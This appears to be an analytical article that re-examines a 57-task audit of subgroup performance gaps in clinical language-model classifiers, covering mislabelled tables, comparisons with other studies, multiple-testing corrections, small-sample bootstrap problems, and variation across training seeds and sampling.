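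$$0.5607 \times 25.80 + 0.4393 \times 38.03 = 31.17$$

Swapping the two base rates gives the right total:

$$0.5607 \times 38.03 + 0.4393 \times 25.80 = 32.66$$

In the same test, swapping the columns reproduces the overall rate to within rounding for all 57 tasks, while the columns as printed do so for none.

The swapped columns are almost certainly the base rates. The sums would also work if the base rates were correct and 56.07% were the share of women, but an independent count by Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, found that 44% of MIMIC-III patients are women, which matches a male share of 56%. Zhang and colleagues also refer to a higher prevalence of heart disease among men in MIMIC-III, which contradicts their appendix table as printed.

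This mistake could be confined to a descriptive table, but the figures for the gaps themselves are also odd. In the main table, 9 of the 25 significant parity gaps (36%) favour men. After correction for multiple testing, the appendix reports 23 gaps, of which 67% favour men. Dropping two gaps could raise the share to 9 of 23 at most, or 39%. If the main table's labels were reversed, the share would have risen from 64% to 67%, which is quite plausible.

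A simple reversal doesn't explain the whole row, however, because the share of specificity gaps favouring men hardly changes (80% before correction and 81% after). The corrected row also contains impossible percentages. One entry is 67% of 23 tasks, but 15 tasks would be 65% and 16 would be 70%. The corrected entry for recall is 30% of 6, which no whole number of tasks can produce either.

Other appendix tables were also assembled incorrectly. In the two that compare ethnic and insurance groups before and after an attempt to remove the gaps, the headings for corrected and uncorrected results are swapped. In the ethnicity table, five of the original model's specificity entries are copies of its recall entries.

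The project's documents define the sign of the gender gap differently. A positive gap means that the head did better for women in the paper's bar chart and on the poster, but better for men in the CSC2541 assignment from the same winter. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code describe a script that writes each head's fairness metrics to a spreadsheet, and a notebook that merges the results, but they don't specify which gender the script subtracts from which.

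Checking the parity gaps against the corrected base rates doesn't show which labelling is right either. A group with more cases would usually get more flags, but women have the higher base rate on 32 tasks and men on 25, which is too even a split to favour one labelling over the other.

Recall differed by gender on 13 tasks, but which gender the differences favoured will remain uncertain until someone reruns the analysis with verified labels. If the gender labels in the main table are reversed, the majority group had higher recall in 10 of the 24 recall gaps outside insurance, rather than 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complex combinations of illnesses, making any single illness harder to predict. If the labels are reversed, however, men had the lower recall more often, and this explanation would not apply.

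### What a count leaves out

The counts don't show how large the gaps are. The paper plots sizes only for the 13 gender tasks and 7 language tasks with a significant recall gap, and describes them as "at varying levels of disparity". For ethnicity and insurance, which account for 476 of the 567 results, it gives no sizes and doesn't name the tasks, so the typical advantage for Medicare patients could be 3 percentage points or 20.

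The gap needed to reach significance also varies widely between tasks. The all-notes test set should contain about 4,600 records, 15% of the total. At the corrected base rates, that would include roughly 980 men and 520 women with coronary atherosclerosis, but only about 180 men and 150 women with shock. If recall is around 0.7 in both tasks, a gap between men and women must exceed about 5 percentage points to be significant for atherosclerosis and about 10 for shock. An 8-point gap would therefore be counted as significant for atherosclerosis but not for shock, although missing a case of shock is usually more urgent.

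The counts also weight all conditions equally, so a recall gap for disorders of lipid metabolism, such as high cholesterol, adds as much to the total as one for respiratory failure. For the tasks that use discharge summaries, a missed case mostly means that the head failed to find a diagnosis doctors had already made and recorded. That could matter for research or billing but would rarely harm the patient. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that not every gap will correspond to a difference in treatment or outcome.

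Finally, the audit examined each attribute separately, so it can't detect a problem that affects Black women but neither Black men nor white women. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. The attributes are also correlated. Sogancioglu and colleagues found that about 55% of the Black patients in MIMIC-III are women, compared with about 40% of the Asian and Hispanic patients. If a head has lower recall for women of every ethnicity, it will tend to have lower recall for Black patients, even if ethnicity makes no further difference.

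In the CSC2541 assignment, students computed gaps for combinations of gender and ethnicity on 27 tasks. Amir and colleagues found that combining minority groups with fairly rare conditions leaves too few patients to estimate disparities accurately. Comparisons of such combinations in MIMIC-III would therefore probably yield few statistically significant gaps, even if the true gaps were large.

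## Do other models and datasets show the same gaps?

Some of the gaps recur in other models and datasets. Studies that compare patients by insurance or age often find a difference, even when they don't use a pretrained model, but the favoured group changes with the task and the metric. Gender differences are mostly small, and evidence for low recall among Hispanic patients is mixed. Nobody appears to have repeated the 57-task audit with a current language model, and the existing studies differ from it in several ways at once, including the outcome, the training method and the measure of error.

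### Word counts instead of BERT

If the gaps came only from pretraining, a model without any pretraining should not have them. Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) tested such a model a year before the audit, in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*. They used logistic regression to predict death in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, leaving out discharge summaries. The model's inputs were TF-IDF scores for the 5,000 most frequent words. These scores measure how often a word occurs in a note and give less weight to words that are common across all notes.

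This simple model reached an AUROC of 0.84. The audit's head for the same outcome reached 0.87 on a somewhat different set of patients, with age and severity scores as extra inputs. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier's error rate, the share of all patients whose outcome it gets wrong, was significantly higher for women than for men and much higher for publicly insured patients than for privately insured ones.

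They ran the same method on 4,214 notes from 3,202 psychiatric patients at a New England hospital, this time to predict readmission within 30 days. The insurance result reversed, with more errors for privately insured patients. Error rates were also highest for women and for Black patients, but neither difference was significant in this much smaller dataset.

Base rates might explain the reversal. Publicly insured patients died more often in intensive care, and privately insured patients returned more often to the psychiatric hospital, so in both datasets the group with more errors also had more cases. A classifier that never flags anyone has an error rate equal to the base rate, because it misses every case and makes no other errors. If 15% of one group and 8% of another die, its error rates for the two groups are 15% and 8%, even though it ignores the text. Logistic regression can come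 close to this when the outcome is rare, because it flags few patients at its usual threshold of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues mention the base rates but offer another explanation, that predictions from notes are better for the group that uses a care setting more regularly. They identify the more regular users as publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. Their results contradict this explanation, because those groups had the higher error rates.

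Even so, a classifier can have subgroup gaps without a pretrained model. Determining whether pretraining makes them larger or smaller would require testing both kinds of model on the same patients with the same metric. The audit's released code includes no word-count baseline.

### Diagnosis codes from discharge summaries

*Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (Jones, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the audit's diagnosis tasks. The study used 331,794 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, which covers later years at the same Boston hospital, and trained three models to predict which of the 100 most frequent diagnosis codes each stay had received. The models were ClinicalBERT, GatorTron and Clinical Longformer, all pretrained on data that included MIMIC text. ClinicalBERT and GatorTron read up to 512 tokens of a summary, and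 Clinical Longformer read up to 4,096. The paper doesn't mention freezing any weights, so training probably updated all of them.

These are the results for GatorTron, in percent:

| Group | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 46.8 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| Women | 47.0 | 60.4 | 94.3 |
| White | 47.7 | 60.5 | 94.1 |
| Black | 47.8 | 61.0 | 94.3 |
| Hispanic | 43.3 | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| Asian | 41.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 |
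| Medicare | 53.2 | 62.1 | 93.6 |
| Medicaid | 40.2 | 56.2 | 94.2 |
| Other insurance | 42.9 | 58.9 | 94.6 |
| Aged 18–29 | 22.9 | 44.3 | 95.2 |
| Aged 90 and over | 55.6 | 63.4 | 93.4 |

Recall is 13 points higher for Medicare patients than for Medicaid patients, yet AUROC is slightly higher for Medicaid patients. The same reversal is stronger between age groups. Which group has better results therefore depends on the metric, partly because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. ClinicalBERT has nearly the same insurance gap in recall and the same reversal. Longformer has the recall gap too, but its AUROC difference is within the margin of error.

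The recall column probably exaggerates the gaps. For patients aged 18 to 29, GatorTron has a precision of 34.5, a recall of 22.9 and an F1 of 44.3. An F1 score can't be higher than both precision and recall, so the columns must use different kinds of average. The F1 column pools all the decisions in a group. The recall column seems to average each patient's own recall, since the published correlations for that version match the table. When averaging this way, common software gives a recall of zero to a patient with none of the 100 codes, even if the model correctly predicts none. If Jones and colleagues kept that default, groups with many such patients, probably including young patients, would automatically get a low recall.

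Pooled F1 avoids this problem. It is still 6 points higher for Medicare patients than for Medicaid patients, but the gap between White and Hispanic patients almost disappears.

Insurance also accounts for part of the ethnic gap in recall. GatorTron's recall is 53.3 for both White and Hispanic patients on Medicare, and 40.9 and 40.5 for those on Medicaid. The two groups differ clearly only among patients with other insurance, at 43.2 and 38.7. A smaller share of Hispanic patients have Medicare. If they had the same mix of insurance as White patients, the overall gap would shrink from 4.4 points to about 2.3. The insurance gap persists within every ethnic group, at 12 to 20 points.

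Age could in turn explain the insurance gap, since the median Medicare patient is 72 and the median Medicaid patient is 48. The published results combine insurance with ethnicity but not with age, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

### Is it group size or similarity?

Jones and colleagues found little support for the common explanation that subgroup gaps arise because models learn less about small groups. Recall was highest for patients aged 90 and over, who make up only 3.3% of the test data, and group size did not correlate significantly with performance.

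Longformer tended to perform worse for groups with more unusual diagnoses. Each group's profile was the average of its patients' codes, expressed as 100 frequencies. The cosine distance between this profile and that of the whole test set is 0 when the two have the same proportions and grows as they diverge. The correlation between distance and performance was −0.72 for recall averaged by patient and −0.97 for macro F1, which gives each of the 100 codes equal weight.

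Much of this comes from patients aged 18 to 29, whose distance is 0.357, while no other group exceeds 0.095. Without them, the correlation recomputed from the published figures falls to about −0.1 for recall and −0.77 for macro F1. The macro F1 result holds up better, but F1 also tends to be low for codes that are rare in a group, regardless of what the model has learned.

Two other age groups fit the similarity explanation poorly. Patients aged 30 to 49 and those aged 90 and over are about equally far from the overall profile (0.095 and 0.092), but Longformer's recall is 50.0 for the younger group and 70.6 for the older one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the oldest patients benefit from resembling the large group aged 70 to 89. This is plausible, but it would mean that distance from the average patient is not quite the right measure of similarity. Their evidence that group size is not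 the sole cause is more convincing than their evidence that similarity explains the gaps instead.

### Large language models

One can also describe a patient to a large language model and ask for the diagnoses, without training a classifier. In *CLIBENCH*, Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,081 stays in MIMIC-IV and compared patient groups for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, both long since overtaken by newer models. F1 was marginally higher for men, higher for Medicare patients than for others, and clearly lower for patients whose race was unknown. Ma and colleagues plot these differences but don't give the values.

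The Medicare result agrees with the audit, but the prompt included the patient's race, gender and insurance, so those words could have affected the models' output directly. The models also listed about as many diagnoses for patients with few conditions as for patients with many, so precision rose and recall fell as the number of true diagnoses increased. Part of the insurance difference may therefore reflect how many conditions the patients had.

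In later work on predicting risk from notes, the direction of the gaps varies by model. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compares a graph-based model, a recurrent network and two models based on language models, using MIMIC-IV and one other collection of notes. The graph-based model was slightly biased against women, while the two based on language models were slightly biased against men. Asian patients fared worst in most models. On MIMIC-IV, the graph-based model had the best AUROC for the other racial groups but only 0.50, chance level, for Asian patients.

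Other recent studies extract facts that are already in the notes. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes*, published in April 2026, reports gaps in the opposite direction from the audit's. F1 was significantly higher for Hispanic patients (0.82) than for non-Hispanic patients (0.64; p = 0.02). Among insurance groups, Medicare patients scored lowest, at 0.61, compared with 0.74 for privately insured patients and 1.00 for Medicaid patients, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Black patients also scored 1.00. Because overall F1 was only 0.68, the perfect scores suggest that the Medicaid and Black groups contained very few patients.

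### A frozen Llama with 29 test patients

In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026) used a design much closer to the audit's. They froze Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters and trained only a final layer to classify 13 symptoms as present, negated or absent. Most of the test patients had an implanted vagus nerve stimulator, which treats epilepsy and depression. The others had undergone major surgery but did not have the device.

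The largest model had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women and performed consistently across racial groups. The 3-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients.

These numbers are very weak evidence about fairness, because the test set had only 29 patients: 23 with the device and 6 from the surgical group. The surgical data included one Asian and two Black patients. The racial shares reported for the surgical group match whole numbers of its 150 notes, which would mean that the Asian patient contributed one note. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from resampling notes rather than patients, and notes about the same patient resemble each other. Thakkar and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the comparison exploratory.

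### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A larger study suggests that prompted models might have smaller gaps than fine-tuned ones. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, used 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The task was to detect wording that casts a patient in a negative light, so a missed case here is a sentence rather than a disease. They fine-tuned five BERT-type models on 3,543 labelled sentences and compared them with five large language models given instructions and at most 32 examples.

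The largest recall gaps for any model were:

| Attribute | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 5.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Age | 10.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Race | 6.4 points | 1.5 points |

For race and age, each gap is the difference in performance between one group and the median group. Chen, Alfred and Cohen suggest that fine-tuning favours groups that are common in the training data, while a prompted model depends less on that data. The sex and age results fit this explanation fairly well.

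The racial gaps of the prompted models, however, are smaller than sampling error alone would normally produce. The whole dataset has only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients, so even if a model's true recall were the same in every group, its measured recall for Asian patients would have a standard error of about 4 points. Yet none of the 20 combinations of model and number of examples has a racial gap above 1.5 points. Unless this can be explained, the race comparison is weak evidence that prompting is fairer.

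### A study with little difference in diagnosis

Ped-BERT, a BERT-style model that learned from sequences of diagnosis codes instead of notes, predicts the main diagnosis and length of stay at a child's next hospital visit. *Early detection of pediatric health risks using maternal and child health data* (Ilin, 2024) trained and tested the model for these predictions on data from 513,963 mother–baby pairs in California, far more patients than any of the note studies included.

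For diagnosis, Ilin found minimal differences in AUROC by the child's gender and race and by the mother's race and education. Errors were slightly more common for children with short medical histories and for children whose mothers were born in some groups of countries. Gaps were clearer for length of stay. AUROC was 0.840 for girls and 0.818 for boys, and 0.780 for children under three compared with 0.968 for those aged 3 to 17.

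The same pretrained model can thus have almost no gap on one task and a clear gap on another. But as with GatorTron, similar AUROCs for diagnosis don't rule out a gap in recall.

### The missing repeat

As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have repeated the 57-task design, or one of similar scale, on a current language model. Such an audit would train classifiers on the model's frozen embeddings of clinical notes and compare their errors by group.

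Two studies each cover part of this question. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) describes logistic regressions trained on language model embeddings for 15 clinical tasks, and a further test on death, hospitalisation and 23 diseases in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. The embeddings represent coded records, and the study's purpose is to compare how useful different representations are. *FoMoH* (2025) compares six pretrained models on many outcomes and includes tables of sex and racial gaps, but it also uses structured records.

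Small group sizes would make subgroup gaps hard to measure even with the right design. The data for the 15 tasks include 6,739 patients, of whom 298 are Black. Researchers may also lack access to patient attributes. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, published in July 2026, contains no subgroup results because the organisations controlling the data did not allow the researchers to link notes to patient identifiers.

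Recent audits of large language models often change only the patient's stated race or sex in a medical case and check whether the answer changes. According to the review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), one such test, FairMedQA, found accuracy differences of 3 to 19 percentage points across twelve models. This method isolates the effect of the words that name a group, but it can't detect gaps that arise because real patients in two groups have different diseases or differently written notes. The 57-task audit would detect those gaps.

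The table compares the audit's main results with those of the studies that measured something similar. None of those studies has a comparable result for patients who do not speak English.

| Result of the 57-task audit | Similar results | Different results |
|---|---|---|
| Higher recall for Medicare patients | Jones and colleagues: higher recall and F1 than for Medicaid. Ma and colleagues: higher F1 | Chemotherapy study: lowest F1, not significant |
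| Lower recall for Hispanic patients | Jones and colleagues: lower recall than for White patients | Jones and colleagues: almost equal pooled F1. Chemotherapy study: higher F1 |
| Lower recall for Black patients | Chen and colleagues (2019): most errors in psychiatric readmission, not significant | Jones and colleagues: recall equal to White patients |
| Higher recall for Asian patients | None | Jones and colleagues: lowest recall of any ethnic group |
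| Some gender gaps, direction uncertain | Chen and colleagues (2019): more errors for women in intensive care. Ma and colleagues: slightly higher F1 for men | Jones and colleagues: almost equal recall. Thakkar and colleagues: equal precision |

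## How many of the gaps could be chance?

Chance could explain most of the recall gaps that Zhang and colleagues found for white patients, Black patients and language groups, but few of the insurance gaps. Some groups in the test set have only a few true cases. The audit also made 1,710 comparisons and trained each head only once, so some differences would appear even if recall were truly equal in every group.

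### Seven patients with shock

Amir and colleagues rebuilt the diagnosis tasks with the audit's own preprocessing code and got a test set of 4,919 patients. Of these, 3,552 were white, 451 Black, 159 Hispanic and 95 Asian, and the remaining 662 had another ethnicity or none on record. Recall depends only on the patients who have the condition. About 7.2% of patients have a code for shock, so if that rate is the same in every group, the test set has about seven Asian patients with shock.

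| Group | Test patients | Expected shock cases | Change in recall from one more miss | Example | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,552 | 256 | 0.4 points | 179 of 256 | 64% to 75% |
| Black | 451 | 33 | 3 points | 23 of 33 | 53% to 83% |
| Hispanic | 159 | 11 | 9 points | 8 of 11 | 43% to 90% |
| Asian | 95 | 7 | 14 points | 5 of 7 | 36% to 92% |

Recall is close to 70% in all four examples. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions that works fairly well with small samples. For Asian patients, the data are consistent with a head that catches anywhere from just over one in three cases to nine in ten.

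The first-note tasks have even fewer cases. Their test set should contain about 2,500 patients, and only 3.8% of patients in the first-note version of the data have shock. If the ethnic mix is similar to that of the death task, where Amir and colleagues counted 49 Asian test patients, the test set would include about two Asian patients with shock.

The audit's bootstrap is unreliable with so few patients. If a head flags both patients, their recall is 100% in every resample that includes either of them, so the interval has no width. The same happens at 0% if the head misses both. With a true recall of 70%, one of these outcomes occurs 58% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap would then usually show a significant gap between Asian and white patients, even if the head worked equally well for both groups.

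Other researchers have measured this weakness through coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the basic bootstrap's coverage was erratic and routinely below 95% with fewer than 50 observations and a true proportion of at least 0.8. In the small-sample simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that Wilson intervals for accuracy had better coverage than bootstrap intervals.

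### Fifty-seven tests per row

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in an average of one in 20 comparisons with no true difference. With 57 tasks, we should expect about three false alarms for each group and type of gap. Zhang and colleagues found four recall gaps for white patients and five for Black patients. If the tests were independent and no true gaps existed, four or more would appear 32% of the time, and five or more 16% of the time. Seven or more, as they found for Hispanic patients and for language, would appear only 2.3% of the time.

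Chance alone can't explain the full set of results. It would produce about 86 significant gaps in 1,710 comparisons, and the audit found 567. But insurance gaps account for much of that total. Outside insurance, the audit found 54 recall gaps in 399 comparisons, where chance would produce about 20.

### What correction removes

The audit's appendix applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to its p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups do not differ. For example, if an audit has six tests and allows a false discovery rate of 5%, we sort the p-values and compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/6.

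| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.017 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.033 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.042 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.050 | No | No |

Without correction, the first five results would count as significant. The procedure counts only the first three as significant, because the third is the last to meet its threshold. The second is included even though it misses its own threshold.

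These are the counts that Zhang and colleagues report after correction, with the original recall counts for comparison:

| Group | Recall, before | Recall, after | Parity, after | Specificity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 13 | 6 | 23 | 16 |
| English and other languages | 7 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| White | 4 | 0 | 17 | 9 |
| Black | 5 | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
| Asian | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
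| "Other" ethnicity | 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Medicare | 33 | 35 | 51 | 48 |
| Private insurance | 15 | 12 | 41 | 44 |
| Medicaid | 20 | 19 | 32 | 30 |

Excluding insurance, correction reduces the number of recall gaps from 54 to 32, and 17 of those 32 concern Hispanic patients or patients of "other" ethnicity. Before correction, five of the seven recall gaps between language groups favoured patients who did not speak English, but the only one left afterward favours English speakers.

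Correction removes few gaps from the insurance rows because the threshold rises with the number of strong results. With 35 accepted gaps out of 57, the weakest needs a p-value of about 0.031 or less. If a group has only one real gap, that gap needs a p-value below 0.0009. If the p-values came from the audit's 1,000 resamples, they could only change in steps of about 0.001, so a lone gap could pass only if no resample reached zero. The procedure can therefore easily miss a real gap in a row that has few others.

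The corrected counts are also unreliable in their details, because a few, such as Medicare's recall gaps, are higher than the originals. The large drops for white patients and language are consistent with chance, but a difference of one or two gaps between rows means little.

### When one unlucky sample affects many tasks

The calculations so far have treated the 57 tasks as independent, but the tasks share test patients. Suppose the 159 Hispanic test patients happen to include several with unusually short notes. A head may then give those patients low scores for pneumonia, shock and kidney failure, so the same chance variation in the sample produces recall gaps on all three tasks.

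The labels also overlap through the combined tasks and the diagnoses that appear twice. In addition, chronic kidney disease and "hypertension with complications" share many patients, because the billing codes of the time classified kidney disease in a patient with high blood pressure as a complication of the high blood pressure.

This dependence doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which remains about three per row. It makes them cluster, so many rows have none and a few have a lot. If the tasks came in pairs, and both tasks in a pair always gave the same result, the chance of a row having seven or more false alarms would rise from 2.3% to about 5%. With groups of four, it would be about 15%. The real tasks are less tightly linked than that, but seven gaps in the same direction are still clearly weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be.

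The same reasoning applies to the corrected counts, because the false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical audits. When false alarms come in clusters, a single audit can have many more than the average.

### Picking the largest difference

When there were more than two groups, the audit compared each group with the one that differed from it most. This exaggerates gaps because the largest difference tends to involve a group whose measured recall is too high or too low by chance.

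Suppose the true recall for shock is 70% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. Sampling noise would still produce an average absolute gap of about 7 points between white and Black patients. The average gap would be about 19 points between white patients and whichever of the other three groups had the measured recall furthest from theirs. That group would usually be Asian or Hispanic patients, whose recall is hardest to measure.

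The false alarm rate also depends on whether the bootstrap keeps the comparison group fixed. If it does, the rate for white patients is about 13% instead of 5%, which would produce around seven false alarms in 57 tasks. The audit found only four recall gaps for white patients, so its code may have reselected the comparison group in each resample, which widens the intervals of groups in the middle.

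Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for several common summaries of group differences. One is the difference between the highest and lowest group, which is also the audit's gap for those two groups. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, every summary overstated the true differences on average. For the variance across groups, they derived the size of the error:

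$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

K is the number of groups, and σ²ₖ is the variance that sampling noise adds to the result for group k. For a recall of r measured on n cases, we can estimate σ²ₖ as r(1 − r)/n. Subtracting the average σ²ₖ from the observed variance gives a corrected estimate.

Suppose a head catches 179 of 256 white patients with shock, 21 of 33 Black patients, 6 of 11 Hispanic patients and 5 of 7 Asian patients. Recall ranges from 55% to 71%, and its variance across the groups is 0.0059. But the average noise term is 0.0149, more than twice as large. Subtracting the noise from the variance gives a negative estimate, so we set it to zero. The 17-point gap between the best and worst groups is therefore no evidence that recall truly differs.

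The bootstrap doesn't solve this. It treats the observed recalls as the truth and adds a second round of sampling noise to them, so the spread in each resample is too large twice over. Subtracting the noise once leaves the results too high. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much in each resample:

$$\hat{\sigma}_k^{2*} = \frac{2r_k^*(1-r_k^*)}{n_k} - \frac{r_k^*(1-r_k^*)}{n_k^2}$$

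Here r*ₖ is the recall of group k in the resample. The method was tested on 100 simulated groups with an average of 50 people each. When true performance was equal across groups, the 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero with no correction or one correction, but contained it more than 99% of the time with two. When true performance ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and the groups were the same size, the intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time with no correction, 68% with one and 95% with two.

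The audit has five ethnic groups and three insurance groups, far fewer than the simulation, so the simulation's coverage figures don't apply directly. But Lum and colleagues found the same problem in a census dataset that researchers often use to predict income. They compared true positive rates (recall) across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

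Their estimator can understate the noise in very small groups. If a head catches all seven cases in a group, for example, the estimated noise is zero. The estimator also measures only how much recall varies across all the groups, not which group is worse off.

A permutation test is another way to account for picking the largest difference. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and training seed. One can recompute the largest gap after each shuffle and check how often it matches or exceeds the observed one. The comparison is fair because the largest gap is picked the same way in the shuffled and real data.

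### Training again with another seed

All the methods so far treat the trained head as fixed, although a different random seed would have produced a different head. Amir and colleagues measured the effect of the seed by training classifiers for death in hospital and the 25 diagnoses with 1,000 pairs of seeds. One seed in each pair set the starting weights, and the other set the order of the training data. They used a ClinicalBERT model with a linear layer on top, and gave it nursing and physician notes but no discharge summaries. They describe the classifiers as fine-tuned, though the high learning rate and the number of runs suggest that they trained only the linear layer.

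They then kept the seeds whose AUROC on the validation patients was within 0.01 of the best. Someone choosing a model by overall performance would have little reason to prefer one of these seeds. Yet for shock, the AUROC of individual groups ranged from about 0.10 below the overall figure to about 0.05 above it. Results varied most for the small ethnic groups. Selecting for good overall performance reduced the gaps somewhat, because the poorly performing seeds tended to have larger gaps.

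Amir and colleagues tried to pick seeds that produced fairer classifiers, using three selection rules that took account of group performance on the validation patients. None gave a statistically significant improvement. In most tasks, a seed's gaps on the validation patients had little or no correlation with its gaps on the test patients. A classifier that was worse for Hispanic patients in general should be worse for them in both sets, so the weak correlation suggests that much of the variation in gaps comes from how each classifier happens to rank a few patients.

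In another check, every group in the test set, including men and white patients, was cut to the size of the smallest group. Results for the majority groups then varied about as much as those for the minorities. The larger variation for minority patients therefore seems to come mostly from their small numbers in the test set, and it doesn't show that training is less stable for them.

Studies of other tasks suggest that training can matter more than this. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models to detect toxic text. They compared true and false positive rates between posts that mention religion and posts that don't, and reported the larger of the two gaps. For one model, this gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 depending on the seed, while accuracy, averaged over toxic and harmless posts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*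 (2026) compared six training runs of a speech recognition model. For Black speakers, who had the worst results, the spread across runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single run.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of this variation to the order of the training data. They trained small networks 50 times on census data, and on photographs that a pretrained image model had turned into vectors, which resembles the audit's frozen design. When runs shared the same data order but had different starting weights, their gaps rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9; when they shared starting weights but not data order, the correlation was close to zero. The most recent training examples had the greatest influence, so the gap could change a lot between successive passes through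 the data. Checking the gap after each of many passes in a single run therefore gave nearly the same spread as training many times, with much less computation.

### The audit with 100 seeds

In an appendix, Amir and colleagues reran about half of the audit's 57 tasks (the death task and the first-note diagnoses) with 100 seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their recall results across seeds. If there were no true gaps and the test had a 5% false-positive rate, each row should have about 1.4 significant results.

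| Group | Significant recall gaps, original audit (57 tasks) | Significant recall gaps, rerun (28 tasks) | Share favouring the group, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (against women) | 13 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 68% ± 25 |
| White | 4 | 2.5 ± 1.5 | 93% ± 22 |
| Black | 5 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 38% ± 21 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 5.1 ± 1.6 | 8% ± 11 |
| Asian | 8 | 6.1 ± 1.5 | 54% ± 16 |
| "Other" ethnicity | 10 | 10.0 ± 1.7 | 6% ± 5 |
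| Medicare | 33 | 15.0 ± 2.0 | 94% ± 10 |
| Private insurance | 15 | 7.1 ± 1.4 | 11% ± 9 |
| Medicaid | 20 | 9.0 ± 1.7 | 9% ± 8 |

For language, they found 3.1 ± 1.4 gaps, split about evenly between the two directions.

Amir and colleagues report that results vary across seeds by up to two tasks and 31 percentage points. Those figures are roughly the standard deviations, so two individual seeds can differ by considerably more. For gender, a single run could easily find as few as one recall gap or as many as five. For insurance, the direction of the gaps was stable, and their number varied little relative to its size.

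They also write that the counts are roughly half the original ones, as expected with half the tasks, but this is true only of insurance and not of ethnicity. The five ethnic groups had 34 significant recall gaps in the full audit, and the rerun found an average of 27.5 in half the tasks. The first-note test set is also smaller, which should make real gaps harder to detect. The gaps might be larger when a head has only one note as input. But the bootstrap fails with two or three cases, which would also produce this pattern and could explain why Asian patients have so many significant gaps with no consistent direction.

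The small standard deviations across seeds show that a gap isn't an accident of training, but it could still be due to chance in which patients are in the test set. All 100 runs used the same test patients, so a group that happened to include a few unusually difficult cases would look worse in nearly every run.

### A model that disagrees with itself

A trained head on a frozen model always gives the same notes the same score. A large language model that writes its answer usually chooses words partly at random, so it can make different decisions from the same notes. Audits that change only the patient's stated race or sex report the flip rate, the share of cases where the decision changes. Because of this randomness, some of those decisions would have changed even if the stated race or sex had stayed the same.

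In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test system called FairMedAgent to measure how often a model changes its answers to an identical case. They gave a model 16 invented patient cases ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case. The model, which its host identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of the comparisons between two runs. This rate, which they call the instability floor, ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

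For a yes-or-no decision, they show that the expected flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \text{average floor} + \delta^2$$

where δ is the change in the probability of a "yes" when the description of the patient changes, and the average is over the floors of the two descriptions. Suppose a model admits a patient 50% of the time under one description and 60% under another. The floors are 0.50 and 0.48, averaging 0.49, and the expected flip rate is 0.50. A ten-point difference in admissions adds only one point to the flip rate.

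A flip rate close to the floor is therefore weak evidence of fairness, since a real effect could easily go undetected. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the flips instead. If race has no effect, flips from "yes" to "no" should be about as common as flips from "no" to "yes".

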